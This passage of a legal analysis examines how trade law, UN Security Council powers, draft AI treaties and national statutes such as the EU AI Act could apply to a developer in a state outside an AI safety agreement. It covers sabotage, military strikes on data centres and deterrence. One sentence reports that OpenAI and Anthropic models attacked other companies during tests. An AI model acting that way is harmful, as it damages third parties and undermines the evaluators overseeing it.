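- It gave some countries three years to adapt and the complainants only four months.
- It gave applicants no formal hearing and no written reasons for a refusal.

The United States kept the law but applied it differently. Countries could now obtain certification for a programme "comparable in effectiveness" to the American one, and the United States made serious efforts to negotiate with governments in Asia. Malaysia complained again and lost in 2001. The Appellate Body held that the United States had to negotiate in good faith but did not have to reach an agreement before it restricted imports.

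These rulings support certification by country if it depends on how well a country's system works, but they do not support excluding a country for staying out of a treaty. An AI ban would also face a stricter test at the first stage, because it would rely on the exception for life and health, which requires that a measure be necessary. The exception for natural resources requires only that a measure "relate to" conservation.

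### The security exceptions

Article XXI of the GATT and Article XIV *bis* of the GATS allow a state to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. Trager and colleagues emphasise that wording but do not discuss when the exception applies. Apart from specific cases such as nuclear materials and military supplies, it covers only action taken in time of war or "other emergency in international relations".

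A WTO panel interpreted those words in *Russia–Traffic in Transit* (2019), after Ukraine complained that Russia had restricted the passage of Ukrainian goods through its territory to Kazakhstan and other countries. Russia argued that the panel could not review its decision. The panel disagreed, holding that it must decide objectively whether an emergency exists. It described an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state, and said that ordinary political or economic disputes are not enough.

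The panel let Russia identify its own security interests and choose its measures, provided it acted in good faith. The further a situation is from war, the more fully a state must explain those interests, and its measures must be plausibly connected to them. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine had deteriorated so badly since 2014 that the UN General Assembly had recognised that the situation involved armed conflict.

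*Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* concludes that sanctions over sufficiently serious AI abuses would qualify. For example, it considers the situation in Hong Kong likely to be serious enough to justify restricting technology exports. In December 2022, however, a WTO panel reviewing a US requirement that goods from Hong Kong be marked "China" found that relations had not deteriorated to the level of an emergency. Another panel rejected the argument that a worldwide surplus of steel was an emergency justifying American tariffs. The United States rejects both rulings and maintains that each state alone decides what its security requires.

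F's release does not create an emergency on the facts given, since nobody has shown that the model is dangerous, and N's refusal to sign the AI agreement is an ordinary political disagreement. The exception might apply if F's model helped people attempt a biological attack and N refused to act, especially if this led to a crisis between N and the party states.

The same articles also protect measures that carry out a state's obligations under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security. *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* argues that sanctions to protect human rights could qualify, because the Charter commits members to promote those rights. No panel had ruled on this exception when the chapter appeared. It most clearly covers sanctions that the Security Council has ordered, and the argument for extending it to a group of states enforcing their own AI treaty is weak.

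### How the model was tested, or what its home state signed

A party state could ban the supply of any advanced model that has not passed adequate safety tests, wherever its developer is based, or of any advanced model from a state outside the AI agreement. The first ban concerns a feature of the model that affects its users. The second also excludes safe models from non-party states and may admit unsafe ones from badly supervised party states, which makes it look like pressure on non-party states to sign.

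| The party state's law | F's model is untested | F's model passed equivalent tests in N |
|---|---|---|
| Bans models without adequate tests | Defensible if the law also applies to domestic models | F should get access; a refusal would be hard to defend |
| Bans models from non-party states | Hard to defend, because a law on testing would achieve the same aim | Very hard to defend; close to the first American shrimp ban |

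Suppose first that F's model is untested. Under a law on testing, the party state would argue that it cannot judge the danger until someone has examined the model. F could gain access by submitting to tests, so N would struggle to name a less restrictive alternative. The party state's case is weakest on the quality of the tests. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly alter a model's results. They also quote the UK's AI Security Institute, which said in 2024 that evaluations could not certify a system as safe. The party state can reply that a test may reveal some dangers without ruling out all of them. WTO law also lets each state choose how much risk to accept, as the Appellate Body confirmed in 2001 when it upheld a French ban on asbestos.

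The law that excludes all models from non-party states would keep out the same untested model, but N could challenge the law itself as well as its application to F. N would point out that a law on testing was available and would have restricted trade less.

If F's model has passed tests in N as demanding as those in the AI agreement, the law on testing should admit the model, provided that the law recognises foreign results. Article VII of the GATS encourages such recognition by requiring a state that recognises certificates from some countries to give others an adequate opportunity to show that theirs deserve the same treatment. A law that still excluded F because N had not signed the agreement would repeat the mistake the United States made when it turned away shrimp caught with the approved device.

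Trager and colleagues have good reason to consider countries as well as models, because a test before release cannot show whether anyone will supervise later updates, protect the weights from theft or report accidents. A party state may therefore want N to have a competent regulator that it can contact. It can require effective oversight without requiring N to sign the agreement, and its legal position would be safer if F could also qualify directly by accepting inspections and reporting duties. The proposed ban on supply chains that involve any uncertified jurisdiction does not give individual companies that option.

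If enforcement were a condition of certification, N could supervise its developers perfectly and still lose certification for refusing to ban models from a third country. The IAIO could reply that without a ban, N might become a channel for unsafe models, as an outsider to the Montreal Protocol might have resold banned substances. But the IAIO could address that risk by checking the models N exports, without dictating what N's citizens may buy.

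### How an outsider could prove that its tests were equivalent

A fair procedure would start with published requirements for which risks a test must cover, how thorough it must be, and how independent the testers must be. F could then show that its tests met these requirements even if they used different methods. The faults in *US–Shrimp* suggest that the procedure should also include a hearing, written reasons for a refusal, and equal time for every country to adapt.

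The regulator would have to check how much access the testers had, because testers who can only type questions into a model learn less than those who can inspect its weights or retrain it. Scholefield and colleagues note that a public safety institute may be able to get the necessary access and security clearances only for models developed in its own country. They conclude that such institutes would probably need to recognise one another's results, and mention regional institutes as an option for states without their own. If N had no trustworthy institute, F could let one from a party state examine the model.

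Registration is easier to replace. F could file the required notice directly with a party state's authority, and the law should allow this whether or not N has joined the agreement. If the register accepted filings only from developers in party states, F could not register.

### The missing appeals court

N might have a strong case and still be unable to enforce a ruling. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked appointments to it. A state that loses before a panel can still file an appeal, which prevents the panel's report from becoming binding. The United States did this in January 2023 with the rulings on steel and on goods from Hong Kong.

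The EU, China, Japan, Canada and other WTO members have agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators. If both N and the party state belonged to this arrangement, N could still obtain a binding decision. In 2021 the EU also gave itself the power to retaliate against a state that blocks a dispute by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal.

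Even a binding ruling may bring little relief. Only N can bring a WTO case, so F would have to persuade its government to act. The remedies normally do not compensate for sales already lost. In 2007 Antigua won the right to suspend obligations to the United States worth $21 million a year, such as protecting American intellectual property, but the United States did not reopen its market to Antigua's betting companies. A small state outside the agreement could expect a similar result against a large state inside it.

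### Weights do not pass through customs

Customs officers can't stop software from being downloaded the way they can stop a robot at the border. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical products and that export controls would have to evolve to deal with it. To restrict F's weights, a party state would have to regulate the companies under its jurisdiction that host, distribute or run them.

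A model's origin is also hard to trace. Someone in a party state could retrain F's model slightly, rename it and offer it as a local product. Auditors follow certified timber from the forest to the shop, and Trager and colleagues point to digital marks that can show who owns a file and whether anyone has altered it. Such marks would help an honest seller prove where a model came from, but they would not help much against a seller who wanted to hide that it was F's and could leave the mark out.

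The free copies weaken the legal case for a ban as well. N could argue that blocking paid access protects nobody if the same model remains free to download in the party state, so the ban contributes too little to safety to be necessary. The party state could answer that most people lack the computing power to run a large model themselves, and that paid access lets many more people use it. That answer would be stronger if the state also required platforms under its jurisdiction to remove the model's weights.

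## Security Council sanctions, sabotage and armed force

The UN Security Council can impose duties on State N that N has refused to accept by treaty. This is consistent with the rule that treaties bind only states that consent to them, because N agreed to the Council's powers when it joined the United Nations.

### How the Council binds an outsider

Article 39 of the UN Charter lets the Security Council determine that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. The Council can then order measures short of force, such as trade bans and asset freezes, under Article 41, or authorise force under Article 42. Article 25 commits every UN member to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 gives Charter obligations priority over those under any other treaty.

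In 1992, the Council required Libya to surrender two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. Libya argued that a treaty on aviation crimes allowed it to try them itself, but the International Court of Justice (ICJ) declined to protect that right while the case was pending, because the Council's order appeared to prevail over the treaty under Article 103. Article 103 could also help the parties to an AI agreement. If the Council banned exports of computing capacity to N, a party that had promised N such capacity could stop supplying it without justifying this as a countermeasure.

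A threat to the peace need not involve a breach of law. In 2014 the Council described the Ebola outbreak in Africa as a threat to international peace and security, although no government had caused it. The appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia called the term "more of a political concept" in 1995, but added that the Council must stay within the Charter's purposes and principles. The party states would therefore have to convince enough Council members that Company F's model was dangerous, but would not have to prove that N had failed to take due care over it. Nobody has yet shown that the model is dangerous.

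Lawyers disagree about whether the Council can limit a state's weapons without its consent. Those who say it cannot have some support from the *Nicaragua* judgment, in which the ICJ said that only rules a state has accepted can limit its armaments. Fry (2008) acknowledges this in *Dionysian Disarmament*, a study of the Council's measures on weapons of mass destruction, but argues that they underrate the discretion the Charter gives the Council. The judgment also concerned what the United States could demand on its own, and every UN member has accepted Article 25, which obliges it to carry out the Council's decisions. If the Council can restrict a state's weapons, it can presumably restrict an AI model too.

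### What the Council has asked of states outside the nuclear treaty

The closest precedents concern states outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). On 7 June 1981 Israel, which has never joined the NPT, bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq, which had joined and accepted inspections. In *Resolution 487 (1981)*, the UN Security Council condemned the strike, recognised Iraq's right to redress and called upon Israel "urgently to place its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards", meaning inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 1986 the UN General Assembly noted in *Resolution 41/12* that Israel still refused to comply.

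It is unclear whether Israel had a legal duty to comply. Fry finds commentators about evenly split on whether "calls upon" is an order or a recommendation. He leans towards an order, partly because American, British and French diplomats treated the phrase as binding in debates about Iran in 2006. Pakistan took the opposite view in 2004, telling the Council that a paragraph creates a legal duty only if it begins with "decides" and belongs to a resolution under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter that contains Articles 39 to 42.

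Fry also argues that Resolution 487 imposed parts of the NPT on Israel. Inspectors compare a state's conduct with its commitments. Israel had made hardly any, so Fry reasons that inspections would have been pointless unless the NPT's rules also applied. But the Agency can inspect particular facilities under separate agreements. Fry notes that these agreements need the state's consent, and the resolution makes sense as a request for that consent. Uganda's delegate regretted that the Council had not invoked Chapter VII, which also suggests that the resolution's paragraph on inspections was not an order.

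The Council did not order India and Pakistan to join the NPT either after their nuclear tests of May 1998, which led to American sanctions. In *Security Council resolution 1172 (1998) on international peace and security*, it demanded that they stop testing and called upon them to end their nuclear weapons programmes. It urged them to join the NPT and the test-ban treaty "without delay and without conditions", and encouraged all states to prevent exports that could help the two countries' programmes.

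The resolution does not invoke Chapter VII and imposes no sanctions. According to the United Nations' *Resolution 1172 (1998) Unanimously Adopted* (1998), a summary of the debate, Russia said the economic sanctions the two countries already faced were unjustified. Gambia objected to having different rules for different states. The NPT recognises only the Council's five permanent members as nuclear powers, so an outsider could easily see self-interest in their demands.

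The Council treated North Korea more harshly. North Korea had joined the NPT in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and claimed on 9 October 2006 to have tested a nuclear weapon. Five days later, in *Resolution 1718 (2006)*, the Council demanded that it retract the withdrawal, return to the treaty and accept safeguards. The United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Nuclear Test by Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2006) reports that the Council acted under Chapter VII but ruled out automatic military enforcement. The Council banned supplying North Korea with nuclear technology, large-scale weapons and luxury goods, and permitted cargo inspections.

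The Council also decided that North Korea must give up its nuclear weapons and meet the obligations of NPT parties. The NPT's main rules therefore bound North Korea whether or not its withdrawal was valid. Paulus and Müller (2006), in *Security Council Resolution 1718 on North Korea's Nuclear Test*, considered several of the provisions unusual enough to examine whether they complied with the Charter.

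The Council could likewise order N to have advanced models tested without ordering it to join the AI agreement. In 1991, the Council similarly required Iraq to destroy its biological weapons but only invited it to ratify the convention that bans them.

### A resolution that binds every state

The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540 (2004)* under Chapter VII, and it applies to all states, including those outside the arms treaties. It forbids states to support private actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws against such activity and set up domestic controls. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* explains that they must report on their progress to a committee of the Council.

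The resolution already requires N to have laws that prohibit private actors from helping others make biological weapons. It does not require anyone to test a general-purpose AI model, which is not a weapon. But if N learned that F was knowingly helping a group produce a dangerous pathogen, N would be legally required to act against F.

Critics complained that the Council was acting as a legislature. It usually responds to a particular crisis, whereas Resolution 1540 sets general rules for every state without an end date, much as a treaty does for its parties. India and others argued that the Charter does not give fifteen states the power to write laws for the rest. The drafting process added to the criticism because, according to Reaching Critical Will, the permanent members debated an American draft for months before they opened the discussion to the elected members.

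Supporters answered that Article 39 covers any threat to the peace, whether or not it comes from a particular state. They also noted that the existing treaties hardly dealt with private actors. According to the Security Council's record of the meeting, France said that the new committee would take all its decisions unanimously, and called this the best guarantee that the resolution would be implemented dispassionately.

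The Council adopted the resolution unanimously and has renewed the committee's mandate several times, so the critics did not prevail. They would have a better case against a similar resolution on AI. Hardly any government defends private possession of biological weapons, but AI models are ordinary commercial products, and governments disagree about which ones are dangerous. A resolution on models that substantially help people make such weapons would be easier to defend than one requiring states to register every advanced model.

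### The veto

A Council decision of this kind needs nine of the fifteen votes, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto it. A permanent member may vote on Chapter VII measures even when they concern its own conduct. The Council therefore cannot bind the United States or China, the two leading AI powers, unless that state lets the resolution pass.

A permanent member may use its veto to protect a smaller state. China and Russia vetoed new sanctions on North Korea in May 2022, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the existing ones. A permanent member could also use its veto to keep sanctions in force after N had done everything the Council asked, because sanctions with no end date continue until the Council votes to lift them.

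### Two draft treaties that provide for force

Some advocates of an AI treaty want its members to be able to act against outsiders without the Council. One example is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters say they are not well versed in international law and offer the text as an illustration. The longer MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues has almost the same article on force but different institutions.

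The book draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency. Its executive council would have fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, and would make most decisions by majority vote. The MIRI draft would start with a council of two, the United States and China, and both would have to agree on any proactive decision.

Both drafts begin by denying chips to non-parties. Under the book draft, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence if unsupervised. Parties would also need the agency's authorisation to sell non-parties any other chip made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, a rule that covers many ordinary processors.

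The MIRI draft has to provide for Taiwan as a cooperative non-party, because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but has a disputed international status. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could follow its approach to the NPT. They note that it is not a party but declares itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts inspections under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

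Article XII of each draft covers a state or other actor, inside or outside the treaty, that tries to develop superintelligence. Except in an emergency, members should first try trade restrictions, economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. If those fail, a member may take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging the project through cyber operations, seizing large groups of AI chips and launching military strikes on AI hardware.

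The drafts limit these actions. The member needs credible evidence, and its action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The member must publish its purpose and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the action to annex territory or change a government.

Each member would decide for itself whether to act, and the executive council would review the action afterwards. Under the book draft, a majority could find the action unjustified. Under the MIRI draft, the United States or China could probably block such a finding against itself. N could not file a complaint under either draft, because only parties may.

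Article XII could apply to much more than deliberate attempts to build superintelligence. Both drafts assume that any unauthorised development beyond their limits is aimed at superintelligence. Those limits include a ban on training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many. If F trained a comparable model in N, members could treat it as an attempt to build superintelligence, even if F only wanted a better customer-service product.

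### "In violation of" a treaty that N never joined

Article XII of the book draft authorises action against a non-party whose activities are "in violation of" the treaty. Because the treaty does not bind N, the phrase can only mean that N, or a company in N, is doing something the treaty forbids its parties to do or allow. Even with more careful wording, the members would need a basis in general international law to act against N.

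The book draft makes a similar claim against former members. Article XV requires a departing state to give twelve months' notice and to remove or disable its large chip clusters under supervision. The state remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves. The members have a slightly better argument in this case because the departing state once agreed to the clause, but they would still have to overcome the UN Charter's ban on force.

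Article 2(4) of the Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against any state. An AI treaty could not add an exception, since the Charter prevails over other treaties. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also voids any treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm, and lawyers generally agree that the ban on aggression is one.

### Self-defence before an attack

Both drafts cite Article 51 of the Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ reserved "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force and held that even supplying rebels with weapons did not qualify. Training an AI model or publishing its weights involves no force. In a 2005 case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, the Court added that Article 51 does not let a state use force to protect wider security interests.

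The drafts respond that superintelligence would be so dangerous, and might arrive so quickly, that self-defence may require pre-emptive action. The classic test for such action comes from the *Caroline* affair. In 1837 British forces crossed from Canada into New York State and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Some lawyers think the Charter now rules out force before an attack begins. Many governments accept such force when an attack is about to happen, but few accept it against a danger that may develop later.

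Supporters of the drafts could argue that the real test is whether a state that waited would lose its last chance to prevent the harm. American and British officials have made similar arguments about terrorists, who attack with little warning. If a superintelligence could defeat every defence as soon as it existed, the last chance would come before its training ended.

This is probably the drafters' best argument, but it assumes that somebody is planning an attack. The drafters mainly fear that a developer will lose control of a system it never meant to use as a weapon, and self-defence does not include a right to prevent accidents abroad. A member would also need strong evidence. In a 2003 case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the ICJ required the United States to prove that Iran had attacked it first, and found the proof insufficient. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that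 nobody knows how much training would produce especially dangerous capabilities, so exceeding their threshold would be weak evidence of an imminent attack.

Israel also claimed to be preventing a future catastrophe when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Fry recounts that Israel feared destruction by a nuclear-armed Iraq and alleged that there was a secret weapons laboratory beneath the reactor. Sigvard Eklund, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that his inspectors had accounted for all the nuclear material and that the vault below the reactor was for maintenance. In Resolution 487, the Council unanimously called the strike a "clear violation" of the Charter. If N had never admitted inspectors, it would look more suspicious than Iraq did. But the resolution also relied on Article 2(4), which protects states whether or not they belong to an arms treaty.

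Scher and colleagues' precedents for Protective Actions include Stuxnet, a reportedly American and Israeli computer program that damaged Iranian centrifuges; the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspections; and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases are better evidence of what powerful states do than of what the law allows. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially claimed Stuxnet, so neither has defended it as lawful. The United States and Britain justified the 1998 bombing by citing earlier Council resolutions on Iraq, but Russia and China rejected that reading. The United States invoked self-defence for its 2025 strikes, which many other governments condemned.

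A strike on F's data centre would be even harder to defend if it were meant to deal with the model F has already released, because the downloaded copies would survive.

### Necessity, sabotage and seizure

The plea of *necessity* fits the fear of an accident better, because it requires neither an attack nor any wrongdoing by N. Under Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state may breach a duty if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The state must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state or of the international community, and must not have contributed to the danger.

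In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker aground outside British waters, to burn off oil that threatened the British coast. Attempts to save the ship had failed, and no government protested. F's data centre, by contrast, would be a working business on N's territory.

In its 1997 judgment on the Danube dams, the ICJ held that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is already certain and inevitable, but it found Hungary's environmental fears too uncertain. Anyone who sabotaged F's next training run would have the same problem. Scher and colleagues report that many experts see roughly a 10 percent chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction, which may justify strong precautions but is far from certainty. If the saboteur's own companies were racing to build similar systems, N could also argue that the saboteur had contributed to the danger.

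Necessity cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, so it could not justify bombing N. At most it could excuse lesser measures, possibly including some cyber operations. Most lawyers would treat an operation that physically wrecked a data centre as force, because its effects resemble those of a bomb. An operation that only corrupted a training run is harder to classify. France regards cyberattacks on its systems as violations of its sovereignty. Britain does not recognise a separate rule on sovereignty in cyberspace, though it accepts that coercive interference in another state's affairs is unlawful.

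Seizing chips on their way to N would also need a legal basis. In December 2002 Spanish forces stopped the *So San*, an apparently stateless ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen. The United States then released the cargo, because no rule of international law prohibited Yemen from buying it. Members of an AI treaty could stop a shipment in their own ports under their own laws. On the high seas they would normally need a Council resolution or the consent of the state whose flag the ship flew.

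### What members can waive

Article XII of both drafts bars members from treating one another's Protective Actions as aggression or responding with reprisals and sanctions. Members can promise this, at least in part, because a state may consent to foreign forces on its territory. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, allows the Union to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. It is less clear whether such advance consent is still valid if the government objects when the troops arrive.

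The members cannot make this promise on N's behalf. If one of them bombed F's data centre without a valid claim of self-defence, N would be the victim of an unlawful attack. It could respond with necessary and proportionate force, ask its allies for help and claim compensation. An ally that belonged to the AI treaty would have promised not to retaliate. But the treaty could not make the attack on N lawful, so the ally could still invoke the right of collective self-defence, and each side might then believe it was defending itself.

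### Deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that does not depend on a treaty. They expect that if one state comes close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, with measures ranging from covert cyber operations to strikes on data centres. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to seek dominance. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the situation of the major powers. To make it more stable, they recommend that governments build data centres away from cities and clarify how they would escalate.

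Whether a state had joined an AI regime would make little difference to its risk. N would be at risk if F seemed close to a decisive breakthrough, but so would a party state whose companies were in the same position.

MAIM is legally difficult because it would have states threaten to strike first in response to AI development, whereas nuclear deterrence normally involves a threat to retaliate for an attack, when the victim may have a right of self-defence. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ said that a threat of force is unlawful if using that force in the same circumstances would be. A government that threatened to bomb N's data centres if F trained a larger model would therefore probably breach Article 2(4) through the threat alone.

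A threat of cyber sabotage below the level of force would not breach that rule, though carrying it out might violate N's sovereignty or amount to unlawful intervention. The sabotage would not qualify as a countermeasure, because N has broken no duty and a state may not take countermeasures against a breach that has not yet happened. Rivals have more freedom to spy on each other's projects, since international law has no general ban on espionage.

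Supporters of MAIM can reply that they are describing how governments will behave, and that governments have sabotaged one another's weapons programmes before. This may well be true, but it does not make the sabotage lawful. The law also complicates deterrence in practice, because deterrence works best when threats are clear, and the more clearly a government threatens force, the harder it is to deny that it has broken the Charter.

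Two rivals, such as the United States and China, could avoid part of this problem by consenting to inspections of each other's data centres and to a procedure for halting a dangerous training run. Their consent would cover only their own projects, so neither could rely on it to sabotage a data centre in N.

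## Fines and market bans on companies under national law

A statute binds companies without their consent, so Company F can escape a party state's law only by staying out of that state's market. Some AI developers have partly done this. For example, the licence for Meta's Llama 4 models grants no rights to people and companies based in the European Union, though Europeans may use products that others build on the models.

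### Territory, nationality and effects

International law limits which foreign companies a state may regulate. The firmest ground is territory, which lets a state regulate what happens within its borders, including the domestic part of a transaction that began abroad. When F sells access to a customer in a party state, part of the sale takes place there even if F's computers are in N.

Nationality lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. On this basis, N can regulate F, but a party state can regulate only its own citizens on F's staff and any subsidiary F has set up under that state's law.

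The effects ground, which is more controversial, covers foreign conduct that causes substantial harm inside the state. American courts have applied it to foreign cartels since 1945. The EU's Court of Justice at first avoided it. In the *Wood Pulp* case of 1988, producers outside the European Community had fixed the prices they charged buyers inside it, and the Court based jurisdiction on their having carried out the agreement there. In a 2017 case about the chip maker Intel, the Court accepted jurisdiction over foreign conduct with foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the Union. A party state would need this ground if F sold nothing in the state but its model caused serious damage there.

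These grounds allow a state to apply its law to F, but not to send officials to N to enforce it. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. A party state can therefore fine F lawfully but still be unable to collect the fine.

### The EU AI Act, from release to fine

Suppose the party states include the EU's members, and F trained its model with more than 10^25 computing operations. The AI Act then presumes that the model is a *general-purpose AI model with systemic risk*, meaning one capable enough to cause serious harm across the Union. The European Commission supervises the providers of such models through its AI Office.

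Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Supplying a model free of charge counts if it is part of a commercial activity, and the Act's recitals mention direct downloads as one way to place a model on the market. The Act therefore covers both F's paid service and its free weights. An open licence can exempt a developer from some documentation duties, but not if the model has systemic risk, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out.

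**Notification.** Under Article 52, F had to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold or learning that it would. This is the Act's nearest equivalent to registration. F could have argued that its model was exceptionally harmless despite its size, but it still had to notify the Commission. The Commission can also designate a model without a notification, even if the model is below the threshold.

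Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before placing the model on the market. The representative keeps the technical documents and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative believes that the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

**Evaluation.** Article 55 requires F to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to reduce the systemic risks it finds. F must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. F does not need the Commission's approval before release. The Act does not require an outside evaluator, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by an American research institute. F breached Article 55 by doing no evaluation.

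The Commission can demand documents under Article 91. If the documents are insufficient or it suspects a systemic risk, it can test the model under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can request that F comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these "requests", but the Commission can fine F for refusing one.

**Fines.** Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. For F the calculation is:

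3% × €2 billion = €60 million

The maximum fine for F is €60 million, since that is more than €15 million. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €250 million would still face a maximum of €15 million. The actual fine must be proportionate and reflect how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The Commission must give F its preliminary findings and a chance to answer them. If fined, F can ask the Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine, though the Court can also increase it.

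Because the percentage applies to worldwide turnover, the fine could exceed everything F earns in Europe. A company with €20 million in European sales might leave the market rather than risk a €60 million fine, while one with €600 million would have good reason to comply.

If F's model had been below the threshold and the Commission had not designated it, EU law would not have required F to make the notification or carry out the evaluation, regardless of what the AI agreement required.

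The Act treats some uses more severely. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that AI systems that generate non-consensual nudes have been banned from the EU market since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover. For F, 7 percent would be €140 million.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. They include evaluating models and restricting access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, so a regulator must check when F released its model before alleging a breach.

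The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler, whose firm represents foreign model providers in the EU, reports that the Office expected these providers to have prepared their documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the EU's voluntary code of practice or found another way to comply. The Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about Article 55.

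According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the Office. The Commission did not name the recipients, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identifies OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had attacked other companies during tests. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies also received requests. A request for information does not mean that a company has broken the law.

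The Commission does not appear to have fined a model provider or restricted a model under these powers by early December 2026. This is not surprising after four months, because the Commission must first gather evidence and hear the company. Its resources are also limited, with 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A unit of that size can examine a few prominent developers closely, but may take a long time to notice a foreign company that has filed nothing.

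### China's filing and security assessment

China regulates AI services offered to the public more than the models behind them. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023, cover services for the public in mainland China, but not research or a company's internal use.

Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials interpret this category broadly enough to include most public chatbots. The provider files with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which reviews the material with the national office. Under the technical standard for assessments, the provider tests its service with a bank of at least 2,000 questions and checks its training data. An app that uses a model already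 on file needs only a simpler registration. The regulator counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024.

The filing requirement comes closer to permission before release than anything in the EU Act, since a provider normally waits for the filing to be accepted before it opens the service to the public. But the assessment covers discrimination, privacy and political content such as incitement to subvert the state. A model could pass it without anyone checking thoroughly whether it helps people make biological weapons.

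Officials act against services that skip these steps. In August 2023, Apple removed more than a hundred generative AI apps from its Chinese store, telling developers they lacked the necessary permits. In 2024, the internet regulator's office in Nanchuan, a district of Chongqing, warned a small operator that had opened an AI service without the assessment and filing, and ordered it to stop. The national regulator began a campaign against AI misuse in April 2025, with unfiled services among its first targets. By June it reported action against more than 3,500 AI products, including some with other faults, such as tools for making fake videos of people.

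Article 20 lets the Cyberspace Administration have other agencies take "technical measures" against a foreign service that breaks Chinese rules, which in practice means blocking it. If F opened an unfiled chatbot to users in China, the authorities could block it without having to locate F's assets or get N's help.

### California, New York and Illinois

American state laws mostly require developers to publish how they manage risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of *frontier models*, general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, the heaviest duties apply to large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, while smaller ones must publish a simpler transparency report.

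If F's model passed the computing threshold, F would be a large developer. It would have to publish a safety framework and, by the time it released each new frontier model, a report on that model. These documents must address catastrophic risk, which ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

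Under California law, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish the required documents, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework, as Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation* (2025) explains. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million.

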